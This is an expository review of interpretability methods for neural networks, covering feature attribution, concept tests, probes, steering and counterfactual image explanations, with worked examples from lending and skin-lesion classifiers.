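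φⱼ = (xⱼ − x̄ⱼ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ ( x̄ + α(x − x̄) ) dα

where x̄ is the baseline. Plain gradients and LIME don't meet both conditions, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

The task is to work out, from the scores alone, which of two behaviours a model has near x. For example, a rejected loan applicant may want to know whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower the model's output. Call the lowest probability of a right answer among models whose output rises the specificity, and the lowest among models whose output falls the sensitivity. For any rule that turns scores into answers,

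specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A person who ignores the scores and tosses a coin gets one half on each, which already reaches the limit.

The proof constructs two models that behave in opposite ways near x but have the same score. In a version with one feature, income runs from −1 to 1, the baseline applicants are spread evenly over that range, and our applicant is at 0. Completeness requires the score to equal the output at 0 minus the average output over the baseline applicants.

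- Model A's output equals income up to 0.5, then falls by 15 for each further unit of income.
- Model B's output equals minus income up to 0.5, then falls by 17 for each further unit.

Both models output 0 for the applicant and have an average output of −1, so income scores 0 − (−1) = 1 in each. But a small rise in income raises the output of A and lowers that of B. The steep slopes affect only applicants with incomes above 0.5 and are there only to set the average. Choosing other slopes can give income any score in either model. With many features, linearity allows the same construction for one feature at a time.

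This worst-case result shows that the scores give no guarantee, but a trained network might never resemble A or B. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied average cases. They took curves of the form axⁿ − x, with the coefficient a drawn at random from a bell curve, and showed that for a range of baselines a complete and linear score differs in sign from the slope more than a quarter of the time.

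They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They then used the scores to predict whether raising a feature would raise a network's output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but every method was close to guessing on the images. The poor results on tables are more worrying than those on images, because a user would ask about a single feature such as income. People who look at heat maps usually want to know about whole regions, and the experimenters shifted one pixel at a time, by up to a tenth of its range.

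Bilodeau and colleagues state that a gradient always detects whether a model is sensitive to a feature, provided the range of changes is small enough. How small the range must be depends on the model. A function that is flat at x but climbs steeply right beside it has a gradient of zero at x, and so does a function that never changes. A user who knows a limit on the function's curvature can calculate how small the range must be.

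Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, reach a similar conclusion for several methods. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some patterns of predictions on other inputs that the prediction alone does not. A gradient is uninformative if the user knows only that the model is differentiable, and SHAP is uninformative if the user knows only that the model is a decision tree of unknown depth. Both become informative once the user has the right guarantee, such as a limit on the model's slopes and curvature for gradients or on tree depth for SHAP. A score is therefore more informative when it comes with evidence that the model is simple or smooth.

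### Querying the network directly

Anyone who can run the model can easily answer the question about income by changing the income and seeing how the output changes. Bilodeau and colleagues' positive result is that once the user has stated the question precisely, repeated runs of the model can answer it with a guarantee that SHAP can't give.

Suppose the output can't change by more than 1 for each unit of a feature, and the user wants to know whether raising the feature by up to 0.05 can change the output by 0.01 or more. If the change reaches 0.01 at some point, it must be above zero everywhere within 0.01 of that point. At least one of four evenly spaced test values must fall within that stretch, so four runs plus the original are enough.

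The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, and the same limits, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 runs detect a sensitive model more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. For a large network, the limit on how fast the output can change may be unknown or enormous. This is a problem only when no run changes the output, because a run that does change it shows that the model is sensitive to the feature, whatever the limit is. Imposing the same limit doesn't exempt SHAP or integrated gradients from the main theorem, because its proof still works for models that obey the limit.

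Winkler and colleagues' study of scale bars is an example of direct querying. They used 780 altered images to answer a specific question about specific bars, without any feature scores. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) takes the theorem as support for methods built around a particular task over general-purpose scores such as SHAP. This reading seems right.

### How much masked images can reveal

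Like direct queries, LIME and Kernel SHAP take computation, because they run the network on hundreds or thousands of partly masked inputs. *The Query Channel* (Karakaya and Ercetin, 2026) calculates how many runs such methods need. Even if a short explanation exists, which is the question Rao's theorems address, masking may not find it with fewer runs.

They treat the explanation as a message and each run as one use of a noisy telephone line. If k of the d patches in an image matter, the message is which k they are. There are "d choose k" possibilities, so identifying the right one takes

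H = log₂ (d choose k) bits

Each run supplies at most C bits, the capacity of the line. If the output is a weighted sum of the patches present plus random noise, a run with a given mask supplies at most

½ log₂ (1 + signal variance / noise variance) bits

A ratio of 3 gives one bit per run, and raising it to 15 gives only two. T runs can't supply more than T × C bits, so a reliable explanation needs at least H/C runs. If H stays above T × C by a fixed proportion as both grow, the probability of naming the wrong set of patches approaches 1, whatever analysis is used. With more than H/C runs, an exhaustive search through all the possible sets becomes reliable.

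The limit explains why finer heat maps can be worse. Suppose a face takes up 5% of a photograph and each run supplies one bit. With 60 patches, the face covers 3, and finding them takes about 15 bits. With 10,000 pixels, it covers 500, and finding them takes about 2,860 bits. So 800 runs are ample for finding the patches but far too few for finding the pixels. Scoring each pixel on a 16-step scale would take 40,000 bits.

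Karakaya and Ercetin tested the theory in simulations. With 12 features of which 2 mattered, exhaustive search began to succeed at around the calculated number of runs. The kind of regression LIME uses needed more runs, and the kind Kernel SHAP uses needed the most. In another simulation, they used 300 masked versions of a photograph of an astronaut to try to recover the location of the face. The recovered map matched the true location well when there were far fewer than 150 patches, but the match collapsed as the number approached 300. In these simulations they queried a formula they had written themselves, which added up the brightness of the face and some random noise, so the results don't show where the limit lies for a trained network.

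The theory depends heavily on the noise, but an ordinary network gives the same output every time it receives the same masked image. If that output were a weighted sum of 60 patches, 61 runs would give every weight exactly. Karakaya and Ercetin answer that real networks aren't linear, and they count the gap between the network and the linear surrogate as noise. That is reasonable for LIME or Kernel SHAP, but the gap isn't random, and a better surrogate can learn it. In the example of the ruler and the ink mark, no linear surrogate fits, yet four masked images are enough to determine everything the network does with the two features. The limit therefore applies to methods that produce a linear summary, not to querying in general.

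### Which claims a score supports

The claim a score can support depends on how the score is defined. A gradient describes how the output responds to very small changes to one particular input. A LIME coefficient describes the best linear fit to the network's outputs on a particular set of masked copies of the input, and is only as good as that fit. A Shapley value describes the average effect of adding a feature, given a particular way of filling in the missing ones. These are narrow causal claims, since the methods measure how changes to the input affect the output. None of them is mechanistic, because many different internal calculations could produce the same scores.

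A zero doesn't show that a feature has no effect. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee give the SHAP score of feature i as

φᵢ = wᵢ · ( xᵢ − E[xᵢ] )

where wᵢ is the feature's weight and E[xᵢ] is its average value. An applicant with exactly the average income gets a score of zero for income, however heavily the model relies on it. Yet Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of cancer trials in which the researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on how well patients survived. That might have been true, but the scores couldn't establish it.

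A score also describes only one trained model, and another model's scores may differ. When two features carry nearly the same information, equally accurate models can rely on either, as Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads point out in *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026). They report that retraining with a different random seed made SHAP rankings unstable in 68% of 77 public datasets. Averaging the scores of 25 or more models makes the ranking stable, but it leaves interchangeable features tied. A ranking from a single model is therefore poor evidence about which feature matters in the world. (Caraker and colleagues misdescribe Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem as a proof that completeness and linearity can't coexist; SHAP has both.)

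Regulators now treat these scores as useful but limited. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, describes guidance under which supervisors could let insurers use complex AI if they also use tools such as Shapley values or LIME and recognise the tools' limitations. The paper lists inaccuracy, instability and misleading explanations among those limitations. Günther and colleagues, citing earlier research, note that whoever supplies the model can also manipulate the scores.

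Scores are most useful for finding things to check. In the newsgroup example, LIME picked out a suspicious word, and a count of the training data then showed why the classifier had learned it. Researchers plant shortcuts on purpose to test how often scores lead people to them. A lender can likewise use scores to notice that income may have played a part in a refusal. But before telling the applicant that a higher income would have changed the decision, the lender should rerun the model with the higher figure.

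## Testing whether a network uses a named property

A lender can rerun a model with a higher income because income is one of the model's inputs. Many properties people ask about are not inputs, such as the symmetry of a skin lesion, which dermatologists consider. Nobody can make a photographed lesion less symmetric without also changing its area, border or colour. Reimers, Runge and Denzler (2020), in *Determining the Relevance of Features for Deep Neural Networks*, therefore proposed a test that uses unaltered images and looks for a statistical connection between the property and the output. Two other common approaches, concept activation vectors and probes, use the network's internal activations. For each test, a person has to supply a hypothesis, such as "the classifier uses the ruler".

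### Conditional independence tests

This kind of test needs labelled images, the value of the property for each image, and the network's outputs, but not access to its weights.

Simply comparing the outputs for photographs with and without a ruler would be a mistake if malignant lesions have rulers more often. Suppose a test set has 100 malignant and 100 benign lesions, with a ruler in 80 of the malignant photographs and 20 of the benign ones. A classifier that doesn't use rulers is right about 90% of the lesions in each class, whether or not there is a ruler. It answers "malignant" this often:

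| True label | With a ruler | Without a ruler |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant | 72 of 80 (90%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Benign | 2 of 20 (10%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| All | 74 of 100 (74%) | 26 of 100 (26%) |

The 48-point gap in the bottom row disappears within each class.

Statisticians call this comparison within classes "conditioning on the true label". Reimers and colleagues test whether

X ⊥ P | Y

which means that the property X and the output P are statistically independent among images with the same label Y. The test gives a p-value, and if it is low enough they conclude that the network uses the property. They justify this with a principle from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach: if two quantities are dependent, either one causes the other or something else causes both. The output can't have caused the ruler, since the photograph came first. In their causal model, only the label could cause both,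 so any dependence that remains among images with the same label must come from the network's use of the property.

One test of this method used noisy images of a box or a cross. The network had a single small filter, so it could detect only one pattern, but seven patterns of that size appeared in every box and never in a cross. Across all images, all seven were almost perfectly correlated with the output. Among images with the same label, only the pattern in the network's filter was significantly related to the output (p ≥ 0.38 for the other six). Without the noise, each pattern would be equally strong in every box, leaving no variation within the class to test.

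The weak point is the causal model's assumption that all other features of the image are independent of the property. Suppose dermatologists use rulers more often for large lesions, so that size is correlated with the presence of a ruler. Of the 100 malignant lesions, 80 have a ruler, and 70 of those are large. Only 5 of the 20 lesions without a ruler are large. The classifier responds to size and not to rulers, and it correctly labels all 75 large lesions and 15 of the 25 small ones (60%). It is still right 90% of the time, but it correctly labels 76 of the 80 lesions with a ruler (95%) and only 14 of the 20 without one (70%).

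Conditioning on the label leaves a 25-point gap, so with enough photographs the test would wrongly indicate that the classifier uses rulers. Comparing only lesions of the same size would remove the gap, but the researcher would have to think of controlling for size and measure it.

Reimers, Penzel and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *Conditional dependence tests reveal the usage of ABCD rule features* that the features people can name are rarely independent of each other. They tested 23 outputs from skin-lesion classifiers and counted a feature as used if at least two of three independence tests agreed. By this rule, 20 of the 23 outputs used the patient's age, and 22 used the coloured patches that appear in some photographs.

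As a check, they also tested four features with almost no medical information, such as the digit that a handwriting classifier assigned to the lesion's outline. They report two positive results in 92 tests, but their results table contains three. Two of the three were for the image's number in the archive, which the classifier never receives. Images from the same source have consecutive numbers, so the number was probably correlated with visible differences between the sources.

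The result for coloured patches could have a similar explanation. More than 9,000 of the 10,000 images in that test came from a study of moles in children, and photographs from that study often contain patches. The classifiers may have responded to the patches or to something else about those photographs. Pasting patches into other images would help to show which.

The result also depends on the choice of independence test. For the number of different structures visible in a lesion, a linear test was positive for 4 of the 23 outputs and a nonlinear test for 20. Reimers and colleagues suggest that having many structures makes a lesion harder to classify without favouring any one diagnosis. If so, the classifier uses this feature, but in a weaker sense than most readers would assume.

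### Concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced a method called TCAV, short for "testing with concept activation vectors". Its user defines a concept by collecting examples of it, sometimes as few as 30 pictures. The method also needs random images, images of the class in question and access to the network's internals. To test whether stripes matter to the class "zebra":

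1. Run the striped images and the random images through the network, and record the activations at one layer.
2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The direction at right angles to its boundary, v, is the concept activation vector.
3. For each zebra image, calculate how fast the zebra score changes as the activations move in the direction v.
4. Report the fraction of zebra images for which the score rises.

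In symbols, the quantity in step 3 is

S(x) = ∇h( f(x) ) · v

where f(x) is the list of activations for image x, and h is the rest of the network, which turns activations into the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra images with S(x) > 0.

Step 2 produces a direction even if the "concept" images are random, and that direction can have an extreme score. For example, if h is linear, S is the same for every image, so every direction that has an effect scores exactly 0 or 1. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random images each time. They keep the concept only if a t-test shows that the average score differs from 0.5, the value they expect for a meaningless direction. In one layer of an image classifier, "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed this test.

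A concept that passes may still have a tiny effect. If the scores vary by about 0.1 from run to run, an average of 0.52 over 500 runs is highly significant. The score also counts only the direction of each change, not its size, so a concept that raises the zebra score very slightly in every image scores 1. *α-TCAV* (2026) points out that a concept with no effect on any image scores 0, the same as one that always lowers the class score.

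Kim and colleagues checked TCAV on networks trained with captioned pictures of cabs, cucumbers and zebras. They removed the captions to see how much each network depended on them, and the TCAV scores closely matched the results. They also applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic eye disease. For the mild grade, a type of aneurysm typical of more severe disease had a fairly high score, and the network often mistook mild cases for moderate ones.

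The vector represents whatever distinguishes the example images from the random ones, which may include more than the concept. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, the top three were pinstripes. Similarly, a "ruler" vector made from photographs in a dermatology archive would point partly towards malignancy, so the melanoma score could rise along it even if the network didn't use rulers. Using the same lesions with and without a pasted ruler would avoid most of this problem.

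Results can also depend on the layer and on the random images. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes a network in which the concept "cross" appeared to have a positive influence at one layer and a negative one at the next, perhaps because each layer represents a different part of the concept. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) gives rules for how many random images a stable result requires.

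Even a stable score shows only that a concept is related to the output, as *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) explains. The paper measures how much a whole set of concepts explains by predicting the correct labels from the concepts alone and comparing the accuracy with the network's, after subtracting chance accuracy from both. In its example, a network outputs 1 if an odd number of features are present, and each feature is present half the time. All the features together explain the network completely, but if any one is left out, the rest predict no better than chance.

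### Probes and removal

Researchers label a set of inputs with the value of the property, train a probe on some of them to predict that value from one layer's activations, and measure its accuracy on the rest. If the probe does clearly better than guessing, the activations contain information about the property.

The network may not use that information. Suppose a layer has two activations, one for how dark the lesion is and one for whether there is a ruler, and the melanoma score depends only on the first. A probe can read the ruler perfectly from the second, but changing that activation has no effect on the score. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* classes reports that treat a readable property as one the network computes as a mismatch between measurement and claim. (Probes can even succeed on networks with random weights.)

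Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* that probes can detect a property even when it cannot help a network with its task. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some only on past-tense sentences, so that tense could not help. Probes still identified the tense of new sentences with 78–83% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. For networks trained on the same number of ordinary examples, the figure was 80–83%. Much of the information came from word representations that other researchers had trained beforehand. When the networks learned their word representations from scratch, probe accuracy fell to 61–64%, but it was about the same for both kinds of training.

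The program that sorted sentences by tense was only about 89% accurate, so tense may have varied a little in the training data. A second experiment avoided this problem by using artificial strings of letters. The task was to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, and Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter "c" later in a random half of the strings. Probes detected the "c" well above chance even though it was irrelevant to the task, but smaller networks encoded less of it.

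To find out whether a network uses a property, researchers can remove it from the activations. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this by training a linear probe and deleting the direction it relied on. For a probe with weights w, the new activations are

h′ = h − ( w·h / w·w ) w

With that direction deleted, the probe gives the same answer for every input. A new probe might still find the property in another direction, so the researchers trained one, deleted its direction too, and repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than always choosing the most common answer. They then ran the rest of the network on the altered activations and measured how much its performance fell.

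Deleting directions can do damage whatever information they carry, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted the same number of random directions. Their subject was BERT, a language model, and its task was to predict words:

| Property removed | Probe accuracy (most common answer) | Directions removed | Word accuracy before | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76% (11%) | 738 | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
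| Part of speech | 92% (32%) | 264 | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 94% (86%) | 133 | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% (59%) | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

The evidence that BERT uses part of speech is convincing, because removing that information lowered its word-prediction accuracy by 32 points, while removing random directions lowered it by fewer than five. A probe could also detect the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, but removing that information did not lower BERT's accuracy. Elazar and colleagues conclude that BERT uses grammatical relations too, but the evidence for that is weaker. Removing them meant deleting 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, and deleting 738 at random did almost as much damage.

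Removing a property can also remove others that are correlated with it. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the network the correct value of the property and retrained its last step. Performance recovered fully for part of speech but reached only 74% for grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations had probably destroyed other information. The method can also remove too little, because a property may survive in a nonlinear form that linear probes can't detect.

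### Reading a property and changing behaviour through it

Removal shows whether a network needs a property. In steering, a related intervention, researchers add a multiple of a direction to the activations and check whether the output changes as expected. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, distinguishes three levels of evidence. The lowest is that a probe works on new inputs similar to its training data. The next is that the same probe also gives the right value after a researcher changes the input, for instance by pasting in a ruler. The highest is that steering along the probe's direction changes what the model does.

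Recent experiments have often found a gap between the lower levels and the highest. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that detects whether a language model is processing a true statement. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features, each with its own direction. Only 12 of the 100 features most closely aligned with the probe were also among the 100 to which the model's true-or-false answer was most sensitive. Removing features high on both lists changed 13–27% of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features high only on the probe's list changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%.

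The selection explains part of that difference, because shared features made the second list only if their estimated effect on the answer was large. The gap was also smaller (12% against 8.5%) when Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other. Still, the result is good evidence that a probe's weights alone don't identify what the model relies on.

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) report a larger gap in *Interpretability without actionability*. They gave a language model 400 medical cases, 144 of which described a hazard that needed urgent attention. A probe on the model's activations separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.98, but the model's written answers flagged only 45% of the hazards. The best of their four steering methods corrected 19 of the 79 missed hazards but made the model miss 4 of the 65 it had originally flagged.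 They conclude that the model has nearly perfect knowledge that it fails to act on.

This probably overstates the gap. A better program for reading the model's answers raised the measured share of hazards the model flagged from 45% to 73%. The probe may also have picked up where a case came from, as well as whether it was hazardous. Half of the cases were written by a doctor, and 66% of those were hazardous. The other half were real patient messages, and 6% of those were hazardous. A probe that recognised only the source of a case would reach an AUC of about 0.83. The best steering direction was the average difference between detected and missed hazards, which was only moderately aligned with the direction that separated hazards from harmless cases. So its failure to fix most errors doesn't show that the model ignores what the probe reads.

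Steering and removal can also give different results. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), steering medical language models along a readable direction failed to correct their errors, but erasing that direction lowered performance by 3.6 percentage points, so the models apparently needed it. The paper also cites a case in which steering worked for a property that probes couldn't read. *Representation Without Control* (2026) reasonably treats success at both reading and steering as stronger evidence than either alone.

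### What a negative result supports

A high p-value in an independence test doesn't show that the network ignores the property. In the ruler example, the classifier correctly identified about 90% of malignant lesions, both in photographs with a ruler and in those without one. But only 20 of these photographs had no ruler, so the 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy extends about 15 percentage points either way.

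In their 2020 paper, Reimers and colleagues mistook a non-significant result for evidence that a classifier did not use a property. Birdwatchers distinguish two species of sparrow by yellow marks near the eye and a white throat. The researchers found no significant link between the classifier's output and the size or colour of either marking, with p-values from 0.33 to 0.45, and concluded that none of these features was relevant to the classifier. But with only 120 images, even a simple test for linear correlation would miss a true correlation of 0.2 about four times in ten.

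Their results for lesion symmetry show how easily such findings can change. In 2020 they found that a classifier used symmetry to identify seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth, but not melanoma. In 2021, with different images and independence tests, they found that all nine melanoma classifiers of the same design used symmetry and none of the six seborrheic keratosis classifiers did.

Ravichander and colleagues point out that failing to read a property from a layer can be more informative than succeeding. If no probe of any kind could extract the property, later layers could not be getting it from that layer. But researchers try only a few kinds of probe, so the conclusion is limited to the forms of encoding those probes can detect.

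If removing a property has no effect, that is evidence only about the layer and task tested. In the experiment with phrase boundaries, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's original training, removing information about where phrases start or end lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for random directions. A removal may also have no effect because an earlier layer has already used the information, or because redundant pathways make up for the loss.

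The intervention itself may also have failed. The steering experiment in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) included a check for this. Steering at the point where the model gives its answer should have switched it to a different one, but it changed none of 400 answers, so the researchers declared the whole experiment uninterpretable. A similar check for rulers would be to run the test on a classifier deliberately trained to rely on them, as in Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei's work. If the test misses that reliance, a negative result on another classifier is very weak evidence that it doesn't use rulers.

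## Changing an image until the decision flips

A lender who reruns a model with a higher income has to choose the new figure. A program can instead search for a change that flips the decision. Researchers edit prompts for language models in a similar way, but with images, the smallest change that flips a classifier's decision is usually invisible. Methods that make the change visible rely on an image generator, which may add changes that don't affect the classifier's decision.

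### The search as an optimisation problem

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed counterfactual inputs as explanations for people affected by automated decisions. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, repeat their example of an applicant with an income of £30,000, whom a bank refused a loan. The explanation is that the bank would have offered the loan if the income had been £45,000. In general, the task is to

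minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′

where x is the original input, x′ is the changed one, f is the classifier, y′ is the decision the user asks about, and d measures distance. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, give an easier version that programs often solve in practice, which is to minimise

λ · loss( f(x′), y′ ) + d(x, x′)

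The loss is large when the output is far from y′, and λ sets its weight relative to the distance between x′ and x. The program reduces the weighted sum by gradient descent, adjusting x′ a little at a time.

The choice of distance affects which change the program finds. As a starting point, Wachter and colleagues suggested

d(x, x′) = Σ |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| / MADᵢ

where MADᵢ, the median absolute deviation, is how far a typical person's value of feature i lies from the median. If that is £10,000 for income, a rise of £15,000 counts as 1.5. This distance favours changing a few features a lot over changing many features slightly, so the result is usually short enough to put in a letter.

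### The nearest flip for a linear classifier

For a linear classifier, we can find the nearest flip exactly. Suppose the score is s = w·x + b, and the classifier answers "malignant" when s is positive and "benign" when it is negative. A change δ to the image changes the score by w·δ, so reaching the boundary requires w·δ = −s. The size of w·δ is never more than ‖w‖ × ‖δ‖, where ‖ ‖ is ordinary straight-line length, so δ must have a length of at least |s|/‖w‖. Only a change that points along w is that short:

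x′ = x − ( s / ‖w‖² ) w

Any further step in that direction flips the answer. (Elazar and colleagues used the same kind of projection to delete a property from a language model's activations.)

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, each between 0 and 1. Suppose every weight is 0.01 or −0.01 and the score is 10 units from the boundary. Then ‖w‖² is 150,528 × 0.0001, or about 15, and each value changes by 10 × 0.01 / 15 ≈ 0.007. That is less than two of the 256 brightness levels on an ordinary screen, which is too small to see. Each change barely moves the score, but all 150,528 move it in the same direction and add up to 10. Random noise of the same size would typically move the score by only about 0.03, because most of the contributions would cancel.

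With 100 inputs instead of 150,528, each would have to change by 10, which is ten times its full range. The decision can flip without a visible change because an image has so many values. A deep network isn't linear, but it is approximately linear close to a given image, so its decision can flip the same way.

This is also how attackers make adversarial examples. One standard attack, the fast gradient sign method, changes every pixel value by the same small amount, in whichever direction pushes the model toward a different decision. When all the weights have the same size, as in this example, the attack and the search for the nearest counterfactual produce the same image.

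### What separates an explanation from an attack

Browne and Swift ask why the same calculation gives a helpful explanation for a loan decision and a baffling one for a photograph. Wachter and colleagues had accepted that adversarial examples are a kind of counterfactual, but gave two reasons why these examples don't explain anything.

One suggestion was that attackers use the wrong distance measure, which spreads the change over many pixels. Browne and Swift reply that concentrating the change doesn't help, citing work by Su and colleagues in which changing a single pixel was usually enough to make a network choose another class. The altered pixel is easy to see but doesn't explain the network's decision.

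The other reason was that adversarial images are not "possible worlds", because they wouldn't occur naturally. Browne and Swift answer that people manipulate images all the time, and that some adversarial images still fool networks after someone prints them and photographs the print with a cheap camera.

They argue that the difference lies in whether the changed numbers mean something to people, as income does to a loan applicant and the redness of one pixel does not. A counterfactual that identifies race as the deciding factor in a hiring decision is a good explanation, even though it gives a reason to reject the decision. They suggest that if researchers knew what a network's neurons stood for, a program could search for changes to the neurons' activity instead of changes to pixels. It might then report that a photograph would have been labelled "car" if the neuron for hubcaps had been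 more active.

This seems to be why the loan example is easy to understand. Another common definition of an adversarial example is an input that fools the classifier without changing the true class. That definition is awkward for anyone looking for shortcuts, because it also covers counterfactuals that an auditor would want to see. For example, when Winkler and colleagues added a scale bar to an image of a benign mole, the network called it malignant. The mole was still benign, so the image counts as adversarial, even though it reveals a shortcut.

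### Flips with no training data behind them

Even when every feature is meaningful, a flip may depend on a quirk of the model. For example, a lending model might approve an applicant at £45,000 but refuse the same applicant at £44,000 and £46,000, because training left a small region of approvals where there were no examples.

Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training example without changing the model's answer. An unjustified counterfactual lies in an isolated region with no such example. To look for these regions, they measured the distance from each test case to the nearest correctly classified training example of the other class. They then sampled many points within that distance, kept those the model put in the other class, and linked points that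 were close together. If a group of linked points didn't reach a training example, they extended the search outwards until the group reached one or stopped growing.

This test covered four small datasets and mostly used random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. Between 29% and 81% of the test cases had at least one unjustified counterfactual nearby. The figure varied with the type of model, and on the same housing data it was 63% for a random forest and 29% for a support vector machine.

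Laugel and colleagues then tested three existing search methods on the riskiest cases, where more than a quarter of the nearby points in the other class were unjustified. On the recidivism data, 94–98% of the counterfactuals these methods returned were justified, and the lowest share on any dataset was 63%. So the search methods usually avoided islands, even though islands were common near the test cases.

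An unjustified counterfactual is still true of the model, which would approve the loan at £45,000. It is misleading only if the applicant assumes the model learned this from earlier cases.

Justification doesn't separate explanations from attacks, either. Laugel and colleagues mention early experiments suggesting that adversarial examples are justified under their definition. For example, the malignant side of the linear classifier's boundary is one connected region, so a straight path within it leads from the invisibly altered photograph to any correctly classified melanoma in the training set.

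### How diffusion models keep the changes realistic

To get a change that people can see and recognise, researchers restrict the search to realistic images. Most recent methods do this with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from pictures. During training, a program mixes a real image x₀ with random noise ε:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

As t increases, ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, and the image fades into noise. The network learns to predict ε from xₜ. A program can then produce a new, realistic image by starting from pure noise and removing the predicted noise in many small steps.

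Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, describe how two methods, DVCE and DiME, adapt this to counterfactuals:

1. Add noise to the original image up to about the halfway point. The rough layout survives, but the fine detail is lost.
2. Remove the noise step by step. At each step, shift the image slightly in the direction that raises the classifier's probability for the target class.

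In the standard form of this guidance, the shift is

s · Σ · ∇ log p( y′ | xₜ )

where p is the classifier's probability for the target class, Σ is the variance of the denoising step, and s sets the strength. The diffusion model keeps the picture realistic while the classifier's gradient pulls it towards the target.

Most classifiers weren't trained on half-noisy images, so their gradients on such images aren't much use. DVCE and DiME therefore estimate the finished image at every step and give the classifier that estimate instead. *FiRe* (2026) notes that errors in such estimates can make the gradients unstable.

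The gradients of ordinary classifiers also tend to point towards invisible changes, even on clean images. DVCE, introduced in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2022), addresses this by adding a second classifier trained to resist adversarial examples. It follows the second classifier's gradient, after rotating it where necessary to within 30 degrees of the gradient of the classifier under study. Other methods limit where the image can change. *MaskDiME* (2026), for instance, uses the classifier's gradients to choose which regions the diffusion model may edit.

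### Does the change come from the classifier or the generator?

A realistic counterfactual can be less informative about the classifier than an unrealistic one. *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (2023) gives an example in which the goal is to change an image of a handwritten nine until a network classifies it as a seven. Wachter and colleagues' method produced an image almost identical to the original nine. A method that searches using a generative model produced something much more like a seven, but some of that likeness may come from the generative model rather than the classifier.

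Väth and colleagues tested this directly by trying to explain a classifier with random weights. Its gradients carry no information about what a leopard looks like, so they expected no meaningful changes. They used 300 photographs from six classes, each with a similar class as its target, such as cheetah and leopard. None of the edited images changed the random classifier's decision to the target class. But five properly trained networks assigned between 14% and 23% of the images to the target class, so the edits had made some images look more like the target, at least to those networks.

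The cause was the helper classifier. When Väth and colleagues removed it, the figures fell to between 0% and 4%. They recommend discarding any edited image that doesn't flip the decision of the classifier under study, which would have removed every edit made for the random network.

That check doesn't solve the problem for ordinary classifiers. With the helper, the edits flipped the decisions of four ordinary classifiers 90–99% of the time, but other networks assigned the new label to only 28–64% of the images. Without the helper, the edits still flipped the four classifiers' decisions 71–98% of the time, but other networks assigned the new label to only 1–30% of the images. Most of the changes that led other networks to assign the target class therefore came from the helper.

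Suppose a generator has learned that rulers usually appear beside melanomas. When used to make a mole look malignant, it might darken the mole and add a ruler, even if rulers have no effect on the classifier's output. The user can test each change separately by running the classifier on the original photograph with only the ruler added, and then with only the mole darkened.

An image can also be changed without a generator. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, start from a scan that a classifier calls healthy and find the most similar scan that it calls diseased. They have already used masked copies of the diseased scan to identify a small set of pixels that is enough to produce the "diseased" answer. They then move the values in a small rectangle of the healthy scan towards the values of those pixels until the answer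 flips, enlarging the rectangle if necessary.

The method was tested on 560 brain scans and 277 skin photographs that the classifiers had labeled healthy. When changes to the original were small, it flipped the decision on more images than a diffusion model or an older type of generator did. Under a fairly strict limit on visible change, it flipped the decision on 85% of the brain scans. On the skin photographs, the other two did better once larger changes were allowed.

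Kelly and colleagues argue, correctly, that this removes the generator's influence. But a person still has to choose the shape of the patch and the set of diseased scans, and the edited scan may not look like anything a scanner would produce. Kelly and colleagues accept this because they want to learn about the classifier, not the disease. If a patch that looks nothing like a tumour makes the classifier output "tumour", the edit has revealed a flaw in the classifier.

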